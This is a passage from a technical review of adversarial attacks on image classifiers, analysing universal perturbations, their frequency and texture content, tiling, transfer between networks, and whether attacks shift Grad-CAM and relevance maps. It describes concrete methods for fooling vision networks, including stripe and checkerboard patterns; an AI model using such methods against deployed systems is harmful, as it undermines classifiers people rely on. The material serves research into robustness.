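| VGG16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 56.0% |

The 2017 perturbations came from other trained networks, which helps explain why they did worse here than in their original tests. The wave did about three quarters as well, although choosing it required only two numbers, its vertical and horizontal frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato needed only the networks' predicted labels. On the small images of CIFAR-100, with a frequency chosen for each network, single waves fooled four networks on 72 to 96 per cent of images, compared with 13 to 26 per cent for noise.

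Changing a single pixel by the full 255 units fooled the networks on almost no images. On ImageNet, this is not a fair comparison with the wave, which has a far greater ℓ2 length. On CIFAR, the lengths are similar. A wave of 10 units has a length of about 390, and changing all three colour values of one pixel from 0 to 255 has a length of 442. At roughly the same length, the wave fooled the networks far more often than the single-pixel change.

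Tsuzuku and Sato also tested multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutional layers. Most of these did not share the convolutional networks' weakness to particular frequencies. A wave has the same pixel statistics whichever network receives it, so the network's design must be part of the explanation.

### High frequencies or middle ones

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* links classifiers' vulnerability to universal perturbations to high frequencies. In deep steganography, one neural network turns a secret picture into a faint pattern, which is added to a cover picture, and a second network recovers the secret from the combined picture. Zhang and colleagues used a version in which the pattern does not depend on the cover, so it has to work on any picture, as a universal perturbation does.

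The trained hiding network put the secret into very fine detail. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced its pattern with the secret picture itself at a tenth of its strength, and trained only the recovering network. That network could recover the secret from the pattern alone, but failed when the pattern was added to a photograph. They argue that it could not separate the secret from the photograph because the two now shared low frequencies. The original hiding network had the reverse problem when the cover was random noise, which has plenty of fine detail of its own. The average error in the recovered secret was 98 units per value with noise as the cover, compared with 3.5 with photographs.

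They then tested whether an image classifier, VGG19, is also biased towards fine detail, using hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. In one version, the low part contained only waves of up to 12 cycles across the image. VGG19 labelled the low part correctly 16.1 per cent of the time when it was shown alone, and the high part 23.1 per cent. For the hybrids, it gave the label of the high-frequency photograph 16.0 per cent of the time and that of the low-frequency photograph only 0.9 per cent, although people mostly see the low-frequency photograph in such a hybrid. VGG19 could therefore sometimes identify a photograph from its low frequencies alone, but rarely did so when the high frequencies of another photograph were added.

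Universal perturbations behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues computed a high-pass variant that excluded all waves below 30 cycles in both directions. Its fooling rate on VGG19 was 90.1 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for an unrestricted perturbation. The high-pass rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower on VGG16 and about 8 points lower on ResNet152. Perturbations restricted to low frequencies or kept smooth by a penalty did worse. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations that fool classifiers on most images are strictly high-frequency.

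That seems to contradict Tsuzuku and Sato, who found that ImageNet networks were fairly resistant to high frequencies and most sensitive to middle ones, and that the 2017 perturbations had their energy in that middle range. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) supports them. It computed separate perturbations for low, middle and high bands, and the middle band did much better than the other two. Middle and high frequencies together reached a fooling rate of 91.7 per cent.

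Much of the disagreement is probably about terms, because a filter that removes everything below 30 cycles leaves the range from 30 to 112, which includes most of what anyone would call the middle frequencies. Both sets of results fit the claim that broad gradations are poor at fooling these networks on most images, but the evidence does not support the narrower claim that the finest detail is what fools them. Transfer may also favour different frequencies, as *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) reports that low-frequency perturbations transfer better than high-frequency ones.

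Zhang and colleagues found that a targeted universal attack on VGG19 succeeded every time on some classes but only about 40 per cent of the time on others. The resistant classes had fine repeated patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, and the vulnerable ones had plain surfaces, such as a white washbasin. The researchers also ranked all 1,000 classes by attack success and by high-frequency content, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the rankings. If they used the raw ranks, this doesn't show that the rankings agree, since two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

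A second paper from the same group gives firmer evidence that resistance to a universal perturbation depends partly on the picture. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, computed several universal perturbations for VGG16. Of 50,000 pictures, 1,282 kept their label under one perturbation and 1,307 under another. The two groups shared 1,028 pictures, compared with about 34 expected by chance. The resistant pictures again tended to have strong edges and repeated patterns.

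Pictures full of fine detail are the hardest to fool, even though they have the most high-frequency content after the attack. If high-frequency content caused errors by being abnormal, these pictures should be the easiest to fool. Their resistance suggests instead that a perturbation works when it is strong compared with what the picture already contains at the frequencies the network uses.

### Jigsaws, stripes and checkerboards

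If texture matters this much, crude textures might be enough for an attack. The 2021 paper on data-free perturbations tested this in two ways, which address different questions.

The first experiment changed the images on which the perturbation was computed. Instead of photographs, Zhang and colleagues used artificial jigsaw images, which are smooth within each piece and vary in how finely they are divided. They adjusted the perturbation to make the network's logits for the perturbed jigsaws as different as possible from its logits for the clean ones. Then they measured the fooling rate on real photographs, averaged over five networks:

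| Images used to compute the perturbation | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 61.4% |
| Flat colours | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9% |
| Jigsaws, fixed fineness | 79.4% |
| Jigsaws, varying fineness | 84.1% |

Using real photographs, the original 2017 method achieved an average fooling rate of 82.5 per cent on the same networks. So the training images need some of the spatial structure of photographs, but no recognisable objects. However, this finding concerns the statistics of the training images, and the perturbation itself was still optimised on the network.

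In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used no optimisation. They added horizontal stripes, vertical stripes or checkerboards to ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 units on the 0-to-255 scale, two and a half times the usual limit. They reported accuracy instead of fooling rates. Average accuracy over eight networks was 67.3 per cent with uniform noise, 35.9 with horizontal stripes, 32.3 with vertical stripes and 25.3 with a checkerboard. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which trained its own substitute network and computed a new perturbation for each image, reduced accuracy to 31.2 per cent.

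The comparison with noise somewhat favours the patterns, because noise with values spread evenly between the limits has only about 58 per cent of the ℓ2 length of a pattern that is at the limit everywhere. Comparing the patterns with one another is cleaner. If each is half light and half dark, all three have the same histogram, yet accuracy still differs by more than ten percentage points between the horizontal stripes and the checkerboard.

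Other researchers have borrowed textures from computer graphics, where simple formulas produce noise that resembles natural surfaces. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) noted that universal perturbations look like two such textures, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, and proposed using them as universal perturbations without access to the network's weights. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) did the same with Simplex and Worley noise and also found networks vulnerable.

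### The scale of the texture

Huang and colleagues went on to vary the scale of the texture systematically. They optimised one small tile and repeated it to fill the image, with α copies in each direction. At α = 8, the tile is 28 pixels wide and has 2,352 values to adjust rather than 150,528. With 1,000 training images and a budget of 10 units, the fooling rates were:

| Copies per side (α) | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | MobileNet-v2 |
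|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tiling) | 80.3% | 82.4% | 66.1% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 90.4% | 78.8% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 92.7% | 86.6% | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 78.5% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 54.0% | 79.4% | 51.2% | 74.7% |

A pattern that repeats eight times across the image can contain only Fourier components whose number of cycles across the image is a multiple of eight. Tiling therefore removes most of the low frequencies, which were of little use in earlier experiments. At α = 32, the tile is 7 pixels wide and only a few frequencies remain.

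The unrestricted search could have produced any tiled pattern but failed to find the better ones, so its weaker results don't show that the most harmful pattern is tiled. It probably failed because a search over fewer values is easier, as Huang and colleagues suggest. Their tests with less data support this. With ten training images from ten classes, tiling at α = 8 raised the fooling rate on ResNet50 from 22.0 to 71.7 per cent. With 10,000 images, the best tiled patterns averaged 95.2 per cent over five networks, barely above the 94.9 per cent of the best method without tiling. A repeated local texture is therefore enough for a very strong universal perturbation, and letting the pattern vary freely across the image adds little.

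The repetition also matters. When Huang and colleagues kept only one of the four tiles at α = 2, the fooling rate on ResNet50 fell from 87.2 per cent to between 18.5 and 23.3 per cent. We would expect this if many small effects across the picture add up, as in the linear example. Tiling also improved transfer between networks. Across twelve pairs of networks, using the best tile size for each pair raised the fooling rate by an average of 21 percentage points. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a constraint on texture scale to attacks on models that process images and text together.

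### The same texture on different networks

Each of these textures harms some networks more than others. In the checkerboard experiment, accuracy was 2.3 per cent on MobileNet-v2 and 3.1 per cent on VGG-19, but 50.5 per cent on SENet. The tiled pattern that fooled ResNet50 on 92.7 per cent of images fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on only 23.1 per cent. When Huang and colleagues computed a pattern on the transformer itself, it fooled the transformer on 76.8 per cent of images at a scale of α = 2, but on only 37.2 per cent at α = 8, the scale that had suited ResNet50.

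Training also changes which textures work. Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, studied networks that had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images to make them more resistant. Perturbations computed on these networks were coarser than those computed on ordinary ones, and neighbouring pixels tended to change together, which Li and colleagues call regional homogeneity. They then computed universal perturbations on an ordinary network, adding a step that linked the pixels within each region, such as a stripe of the image. With a budget of 16 units, these perturbations raised the error rates of nine defended systems by an average of 21.6 percentage points, 19.2 points more than the 2017 method did. None of the nine systems was used to compute the perturbations, so this is evidence about transfer. A crude checkerboard with squares 16 pixels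 wide was also effective, producing error rates of 53 to 73 per cent on three of the defences, against 43 to 70 per cent for the perturbations of Li and colleagues.

The kind of data matters too. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computed universal perturbations on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Many looked like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, although the attack had no target. For image-specific perturbations, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that high frequencies did more harm on CIFAR-10, but low frequencies did most of the harm on Tiny ImageNet.

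The most direct evidence on the role of the data comes from *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), which flipped the spectrum of the CIFAR-10 pictures, exchanging low frequencies for high ones, and trained a DenseNet-121 on the result. The image-specific perturbations computed during training flipped as well. Throughout training, their energy was in the high frequencies, with hardly any in the low ones. If certain frequencies were harmful in themselves, the attack should have used the same ones after the training pictures changed. The spatial statistics of a perturbation therefore matter a great deal, but which statistics do harm depends on what the network has learned to respond to.

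## Does a fooled network attend to a different part of the image?

A perturbation built from textures that a network responds to could fool it in two ways. It could shift the network's response to a different part of the image, so that the network labels a patch of carpet instead of the dog lying on it. Or it could change what the network detects in the same place, so that the dog's pixels count as evidence for "wardrobe". Only the first would support the salient-region explanation. Attribution maps can help distinguish the two, but most researchers who have made them for adversarial images studied image-specific perturbations.

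### The same region, a different class

Kotyan and Vargas compared maps for two very different attacks on one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first attack changes a few pixels strongly and needs only the network's outputs. The second, projected gradient descent or PGD, changes every pixel slightly. It takes repeated small steps that increase the network's cost and clips the result to the budget after each step. For clean and attacked pictures alike, Kotyan and Vargas drew gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps for the true class and for the wrong class that the attack produced. These are the changes they described:

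| Map | Few-pixel attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, predicted class | Moves to the changed pixels | Spreads out around the original region |
| Saliency, true class | Changes little | Spreads out |
| Grad-CAM, predicted class | Moves towards the changed pixels or away from them | Stays in the same region |
| Grad-CAM, true class | Changes little | Strongly distorted |

The Grad-CAM result for PGD is the most interesting because the predicted class changes while the highlighted region stays in the same place. The map for the wrong class on the attacked image came to resemble the map for the true class on the clean image.

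For example, suppose two feature maps are both brightest in the cell that contains an animal's head. One counts as evidence for "cat" and the other for "frog", each with a weight of 1. In the clean picture, their values in that cell are 5 and 1, so the network predicts "cat", and the heat map for "cat" has a value of 5 there. If the perturbation changes the values to 1 and 5, the network predicts "frog", and the heat map for "frog" has a value of 5 in the same cell. The map for the predicted class looks the same before and after the attack, while the map for "cat" has dropped from 5 to 1 in that cell.

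Kotyan and Vargas nevertheless concluded that adversarial images divert the network's attention. This describes their few-pixel attack well but fits PGD poorly, unless "diverting attention" includes attending to the same region as evidence for a different class. A universal perturbation is more like the PGD perturbation because both are faint and cover the whole image. Kotyan and Vargas's results therefore suggest that a universal perturbation would leave the Grad-CAM region roughly where it was, but they did not test one.

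Kotyan and Vargas also compared the maps by eye, using a set of examples from one network and images only 32 pixels wide. In a ResNet for images this small, the last convolutional layer typically has a grid of 8 by 8 cells or fewer, so its Grad-CAM map would not show a shift of two or three pixels.

Their saliency maps have a further complication. Kotyan and Vargas define them as derivatives of a class's probability, not of its logit. If $S_k$ is the logit of class *k* and $p_k$ its probability, then

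$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The sum brings in every other class with a noticeable probability. If "cat" and "frog" share nearly all the probability, any pixel change that raises one lowers the other by almost the same amount, so the plain gradient maps for the two classes have nearly the same magnitudes everywhere. Kotyan and Vargas used a modified gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, so their maps need not match. Still, a saliency map for "cat" can change because the network has started responding to signs of a frog, even if its response to signs of a cat hasn't changed.

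Measuring the change would be better than judging it by eye. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines a measure of how well a relevance map survives an attack, and illustrates it with the 30 per cent most relevant pixels of a clean handwritten digit and of its attacked copy. The overlap between two such sets has to be compared with chance, because two unrelated sets that each contain 30 per cent of the pixels would share about 30 per cent of their members. An overlap of 40 per cent would therefore mean that the region had moved almost completely.

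### Lowering one class and raising another

A mistake requires the wrong class to overtake the true one, and a perturbation can bring this about from either side. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) measured the two effects separately, region by region, for targeted image-specific attacks on two ImageNet networks. The method divides the attacked picture *x′* into a grid and removes the perturbation from one grid region at a time. Writing $\delta_i$ for the part of the perturbation in region *i*, *y* for the true class and *t* for the target, the two effects are

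$$\text{suppression}_i=S_y(x'-\delta_i)-S_y(x'),\qquad \text{promotion}_i=S_t(x')-S_t(x'-\delta_i)$$

If restoring a region's clean pixels raises the true class's logit by 0.5 and lowers the target's by 2, the perturbation there was mainly promoting the target. The logarithm of the ratio between the two effects shows whether a region's perturbation mainly suppresses the true class, mainly promotes the target, or does both about equally. Restoring pixels gives firmer evidence than a heat map alone because it measures how changing the image affects the scores.

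The locations of the perturbation's suppressing and promoting parts matched class activation maps, the forerunners of Grad-CAM. When the attack changed a picture's label from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing parts lay on the region that supported "Japanese spaniel" in the clean picture, and the promoting parts lay on the region that supported "bullfrog" in the attacked one. Suppression dominated when a rhinoceros beetle was labelled "ambulance", while promotion dominated when a howler monkey was labelled "paper towel". For a catamaran labelled "container ship", the regions for the two classes overlapped, and changes to the same pixels both suppressed the original class and promoted the new one.

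The salient region may therefore move for some pairs of classes and not for others. The same hull can be evidence for both "catamaran" and "container ship", so the label can change without the region moving. The best evidence for "paper towel" may be somewhere other than the monkey's face. When the experimenters attacked one picture with several target labels, the promoting part of the perturbation changed with the target. Perturbations had similar effects on different pictures with the same true and target labels.

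The paper also describes a test in which the attack could change only the region most important for the true class. The attack then needed a much larger distortion, because it could no longer change the region that supported the target class. This counts against a simple version of the salient-region explanation, in which the network makes a mistake merely because the perturbation disturbs the object it attends to.

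*CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a sharper kind of saliency map, seems to contradict this. Letting PGD's perturbation grow freely in the salient regions, while restricting it elsewhere, reduced its size on ResNet-50 by 56.5 per cent on average and still fooled the network with 99.99 per cent confidence. But *CAMERAS* still allowed some perturbation outside those regions. It also started from PGD, which tends to change pixels everywhere whether they matter or not, so there was a lot of unnecessary perturbation to remove. Both results are compatible with the view that some pixels are more useful to an attacker than others, and that these include pixels outside the true class's region.

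The 2019 paper then examined individual units in a ResNet-152. A unit is one feature map, and its region is the part of the picture where it responds most strongly. After an untargeted PGD attack, the units whose regions changed most usually matched recognisable concepts, such as a material, an object or part of an object, better than randomly chosen units did. This connection was stronger in deeper layers. The attack therefore changes where particular features respond, but a Grad-CAM map could stay much the same because it adds up hundreds of units, and decreases in some can offset increases in others.

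### Where the brightest spot falls

More recent studies report attention measurements that seem to conflict. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that paints short opaque strokes, typically 24 pixels long and 2 wide, over roughly 2 per cent of a picture, or about twenty strokes on a picture 224 pixels wide. The strokes changed ResNet-50's label for 98.4 per cent of the test pictures. Gupta and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for a few of these and report that the bright region often shifted away from the object.

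This agrees with what Kotyan and Vargas saw for the few-pixel attack, but it is probably weak evidence about faint perturbations. An opaque stroke across a dog's eyes hides them, so the network can't use them. Gupta and colleagues also compared the clean image's map for the clean label with the attacked image's map for the new label, so some of the shift may come from mapping a different class.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, reached what looks like the opposite result with a nearly invisible patch. They optimised a square 84 pixels wide, covering 14 per cent of the picture, until the network labelled the picture "toaster". Earlier work on conspicuous patches had argued that a patch works by drawing the classifier's attention. Dutta and Zhang checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside their patch. It fell outside in 53.7 per cent of cases on ResNet-50 and in more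 than 70 per cent on every other network, reaching 81.3 per cent on a Swin transformer. They took this as evidence that their patch does not attract attention.

However, the patch covers only 14 per cent of the picture, and on every network the brightest point fell inside it more often than the 14 per cent expected by chance. On ResNet-50 it did so in 46.3 per cent of cases, more than three times the chance rate. This doesn't show that the patch attracted the brightest point either. Dutta and Zhang chose the patch's position partly by favouring bright areas of the clean picture's Grad-CAM map, so the brightest point may have been there already. They would need to compare how often it falls inside the same square before and after the attack.

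The two studies don't contradict each other. *STROKE* examines whether the brightest point leaves the object, while *IAP* examines whether it lands on the patch, and the point can do the first without the second. When a universal perturbation covers the whole picture, the brightest point always lands on it, so only the first question makes sense.

In *A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) black out one square of the image at a time and measure how much the network's logits change, which shows which squares the decision depends on most. In their example, covering a dog's face makes the network's prediction ambiguous between dog and wolf. They then compute an image-specific perturbation and find that it is strongest in the squares that most affect the logits.

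The match results from the method, which gives the sensitive squares a larger budget than the rest, so it isn't evidence about how networks behave. The effect of the extra budget is a better test of whether these squares matter. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, it raised the success rate of a one-step attack from 82.6 to 83.6 per cent, but the perturbation also became larger. Some or all of the gain may have come from the added size rather than from targeting the sensitive squares.

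### An attack aimed at the heat map

Another way to study attention is to change it deliberately and see what happens to the label. Chen, He and colleagues (2020) did this in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* to improve transfer between networks. They had observed that networks with different architectures produce similar heat maps, which they illustrate with three pictures and the networks VGG19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. If networks attend to the same parts of an image, an attack that disturbs one network's heat map might disturb the others' too.

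Chen and colleagues used a heat map *h*(*x*, *y*) that shows the evidence for class *y* in picture *x*. They computed it with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that separates classes more clearly. Let *x*₀ be the clean picture, *y* its true class and *r* the rival class with the second-highest probability. They tried four losses for the attack to minimize.

The suppress loss adds up the heat for the true class:

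$$L_{\mathrm{supp}}=\|h(x,y)\|_1$$

The distract loss rewards any difference between the new heat map and the clean one, after dividing each by its largest value:

$$L_{\mathrm{dstc}}=-\left\|\frac{h(x,y)}{\max h(x,y)}-\frac{h(x_0,y)}{\max h(x_0,y)}\right\|_1$$

The division removes the map's overall strength but keeps its shape. If three pixels have heat values of 8, 4 and 0, halving them to 4, 2 and 0 gives a difference of 0, because both maps become 1, 0.5 and 0 after the division. Changing the values to 0, 4 and 8 gives a difference of 2. Of the four losses, this one is therefore closest to the salient-region explanation, though it also rewards a map that spreads out or shrinks to a point.

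The last two losses compare the true class with its rival:

$$L_{\mathrm{bdry}}=\|h(x,y)\|_1-\|h(x,r)\|_1$$

$$L_{\log}=\log\|h(x,y)\|_1-\log\|h(x,r)\|_1$$

The first is called the boundary loss and the second the logarithmic boundary loss. They weigh the two classes differently. Suppose the heat for the true class has fallen to 20 and the heat for the rival has risen to 80. Raising the rival's heat by one unit improves the boundary loss as much as lowering the true class's heat by one. With the logarithmic loss, lowering the true class's heat has about four times as much effect, because one unit is a twentieth of 20 but only an eightieth of 80. The logarithmic loss also does not depend on the overall scale of the heat maps, which varies between networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this helps transfer.

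Their final loss, called Attack on Attention, combines the logarithmic loss with the ordinary cross-entropy cost $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$, the cost that PGD tries to increase:

$$L_{\mathrm{AoA}}=L_{\log}-\lambda L_{\mathrm{ce}}$$

They set λ to 1,000 so that the two terms would vary by similar amounts.

Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet50 and then showed the attacked pictures to seven other networks. No pixel value could change by more than 25.5 units, and each attack stopped once the root-mean-square change exceeded 7 units. Nearly all the attacks succeeded on ResNet50 itself, so the losses differ mainly in transfer. The table gives the share of pictures that the second network mislabelled:

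| Loss | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | NASNetLarge | Average of seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 67.8% | 46.8% | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Suppress | 66.8% | 54.8% | 33.0% | 48.3% |
| Distract | 67.1% | 55.5% | 31.0% | 48.2% |
| Boundary | 50.2% | 44.0% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Logarithmic boundary | 74.9% | 59.2% | 36.3% | 54.1% |
| Attack on Attention | 78.7% | 63.9% | 41.0% | 57.4% |

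The distract loss, which rewards a change in the map's shape, and the suppress loss, which reduces the heat for the true class wherever it is, each raised average transfer by about 4 percentage points over PGD. The logarithmic loss, which doesn't depend on location either, raised it by 10 points, so relocating attention can't be the main source of the gain. On DenseNet121, the suppress and distract losses did no better than PGD.

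The boundary loss did worse than PGD on every network, although it too compares the heat of the two classes. Attacking a heat map is evidently no advantage in itself, and much depends on the loss formula. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary attack on the logits would gain as much if its cost compared the two classes by a ratio. They compared their losses with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose average transfer was 44.5 per cent.

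Attacks on heat maps may also be more like attacks on scores than they appear. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a class score among the pixels, so a loss that lowers the total heat will usually lower the score, wherever the heat was. The correspondence is only approximate here, because the variant that Chen and colleagues used starts from a different quantity at the output, and their losses ignore the sign of the heat. Still, it offers a simple explanation for why the suppress loss works without moving the heat.

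Transfer depended far more on the network used to compute the perturbations than on the loss. With perturbations computed on VGG19, average transfer to seven other networks was 72.1 per cent for PGD and 80.0 per cent for Attack on Attention. With InceptionV3, the averages were 32.2 and 40.0 per cent. The attention loss added about 8 points in both cases, but switching from InceptionV3 to VGG19 added about 40. Chen and colleagues suggest that VGG19's clearer heat maps may be the reason. That is possible, but the two networks differ in many other ways that could affect transfer.

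There is also little evidence that the second network's attention moves. Chen and colleagues show one picture for which applying the distract loss to ResNet50 distracted other networks in a similar way. They did not measure how often this happened, or whether it happened more often for the pictures that transferred. The transfer table shows how each loss affects labels, but not how it affects the other networks' heat maps.

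They then used VGG19 to compute attacked versions of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a collection called DAmageNet. To help the attack transfer to other networks, they used a known technique that averages gradients over dimmed copies of each image. Thirteen ordinary networks mislabelled more than 85 per cent of DAmageNet, and five adversarially trained networks mislabelled more than 70 per cent. The root-mean-square change averaged 7.23 units, compared with 10 for a universal perturbation that uses its full ℓ∞ budget at every pixel.

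The word "universal" in the paper's title means "across networks". DAmageNet contains a different perturbation for each of its 50,000 pictures, and the method doesn't require any of them to work on another picture. The results are therefore evidence only about transfer between networks, and they don't help explain why a single pattern fools a network on most images.

### Universal perturbations built from heat maps

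A universal perturbation is the same for every picture, so unlike an image-specific one, it can't be adjusted to match each picture's salient region. If the dog is on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next, a fixed pattern can't concentrate on both dogs without also covering the space between them. At best it can favour the places that are salient on average.

Attribution maps for universal perturbations are rare. A direct test would take several thousand photographs and compute three maps for each: one for the original label, such as "dog", before the perturbation, one for that label after it, and one for the new label. It would then measure how much each pair of maps overlaps. Repeating the test with random noise of equal size would show how much the maps change when the label stays the same.

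Most of the relevant work uses heat maps to build the perturbation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Attacking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, applied the idea of attacking the heat map to universal perturbations. A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Using Attention Information*, reports higher fooling rates on ImageNet and better transfer than older methods. So heat maps can guide the search for a pattern that works on most images, as well as for one that works on several networks. These results don't show whether the pattern succeeds by moving the heat or by weakening it, though weakening it was enough in the transfer experiments of Chen and colleagues.

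The 2022 study *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* tested location more directly. It used PatternNet, a collection of aerial and satellite pictures in 38 classes, and first trained a generator network to produce a universal perturbation with a budget of 10 units. It then reweighted that perturbation in favour of the places that the combined Grad-CAM maps of the training pictures marked as important. The size in the table is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation:

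| Network | Misclassified, before | Misclassified, after | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.72% | 95.75% | 4,035 | 3,375 |
| VGG19 | 94.41% | 94.74% | 4,053 | 3,288 |
| ResNet34 | 95.82% | 95.96% | 3,665 | 3,513 |
| ResNet101 | 97.02% | 97.09% | 4,159 | 3,879 |

The reweighted perturbations were between 4 and 19 per cent smaller and fooled the network just as often. Part of the original pattern was therefore unnecessary, and the saliency maps located some of it. The error rates were too close to 100 per cent to show much more. A pattern that fools the network on 95 per cent of pictures might still work after a uniform reduction of 15 per cent, or after a reduction in randomly chosen places. The study did not try either on the same pattern, so the results don't establish that the salient places matter more than others.

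Reweighting had almost no effect on transfer. Across the twelve pairs of different networks, the share of misclassified pictures changed by at most 0.8 percentage points and fell by 0.2 points on average. This is a modest success for the method, since the perturbations had become smaller. But if universal perturbations transferred mainly because networks share salient regions, strengthening the pattern in those regions should have raised transfer more clearly.

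The study also found dominant labels, with more than 88 per cent of the validation pictures on VGG19 ending up in three of the 38 classes. If the network only shifted its attention from the airplane to whatever lay beside it, the new label should vary with the surroundings.

The strongest result in favour of location comes from radar images. In *ULAN* (2022), Du, Bi and colleagues studied networks that recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar images, where the target is small and clutter fills most of the frame. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to locate the target and placed a small universal pattern over it. This worked about as well as conventional universal perturbations while covering a quarter of the image or less. The pattern is the same for every image, but its position follows the target, so it covers the salient region even when that region moves between images.

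Photographs seem to behave differently. In Huang and colleagues' tiling experiments, a quarter of the pattern fooled ResNet50 far less often than the whole. They removed fixed quarters regardless of where the object was, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. The obvious next step would be to test a quarter-sized pattern over the object in each photograph and, separately, one of the same size over the background. If the pattern on the object fooled the network nearly as often as the full one, location would matter for photographs too. If neither fooled it often, the effect would depend on evidence from the whole picture, much as the scores in the linear example add up over all the pixels.

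## Is the attention shift a cause of the error or a by-product?

A universal perturbation could shift the bright part of a heat map every time without that shift causing the error. Researchers compute the map afterwards from the network's activations or gradients, so the map can't affect the label. For the salient-region explanation to hold, the network must have drawn its evidence from a different part of the image, and that change must have caused the wrong label. But the map could also shift only because the label changed.

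### Maps for the old class and the new one

Class activation mapping, much like Grad-CAM, adds up feature maps weighted for a particular class, so a small change that alters the predicted label can move the bright region. Suppose one feature map responds to a dog's head and counts only towards "dog", and another responds to the floor and counts only towards "wardrobe". In the clean picture their strengths are 5.6 and 5.4, so the label is "dog" and the map for the predicted class is bright at the head. A perturbation changes the strengths to 5.4 and 5.6. The label is now "wardrobe" and the map for the predicted class is bright at the floor, although neither feature changed by more than 4 per cent. The map for "dog" is still bright at the head, only slightly dimmer.

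To separate a change in the network's response from a change in the class being mapped, an experimenter needs to map both the old and the new class on both the clean and the perturbed picture. Kotyan and Vargas mapped both classes, but many comparisons map only the predicted class.

For some kinds of map, a successful attack has to change the maps as a matter of arithmetic. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, considered maps whose values add up to the class score. Let *I*(*x*, *y*) be the map for the original class *y* on the clean picture *x*, let *x′* be the attacked picture and *y′* its new label, and let *f* be the logits. Then

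$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

If a map's values add up to the class score, their total change is at least as large as the change in the score. For the attack to succeed, the fall in the old class's score and the rise in the new one's must together close the gap between them. If "dog" has a logit of 12 on the clean picture and "wardrobe" has 4, the changes in the two maps must total at least 8.

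So a change in maps of this kind is not evidence about the cause of the error. The bound also doesn't restrict where the map changes, since dimming the "dog" map evenly by enough would satisfy it and leave every bright spot in place. Only a change that remains after dividing out the map's overall strength could support the salient-region explanation.

An attacker can hide the change in the map for the correct class or in the map for the wrong class, but not in both. Boopathy and colleagues show this with a picture of a monkey that an attack caused the classifier to label "fish". When they designed the attack to keep the "monkey" map intact, the "fish" map differed even more from its clean version than it did after an ordinary attack.

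They also trained networks to keep their maps stable. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a normally trained network misclassified every attacked digit. Training that penalised changes in the maps of all likely classes raised accuracy to 79 per cent, without the usual adversarial training loss. Penalising changes in the true class's map alone raised it to only 12.5 per cent. But because the maps add up to the scores, the penalty also limits how far the scores can move, so it is unclear whether the networks became robust because their attention stayed in place or because their scores did. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) describes another defence that penalises attention changes. This defence also adds adversarial pictures to the training set, so any gain in robustness has at least two possible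 sources.

### Attention can shift while the label stays

A gradient map can move completely without any change in the score. For example, if a network's score is the larger of two pixel values, 5.0 and 4.9, only the first pixel affects the score, so the whole map sits on that pixel. If a perturbation changes the values to 4.9 and 5.0, the score is still 5.0, but the whole map moves to the second pixel. Real networks contain very many operations that switch between inputs in this way.

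Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for perturbations that change an image's attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested three kinds of attribution map on 512 ImageNet pictures, using the network SqueezeNet. In one picture, a perturbation of at most 8 units per pixel moved the focus of all three maps from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still correctly labelled the picture "trailer truck".

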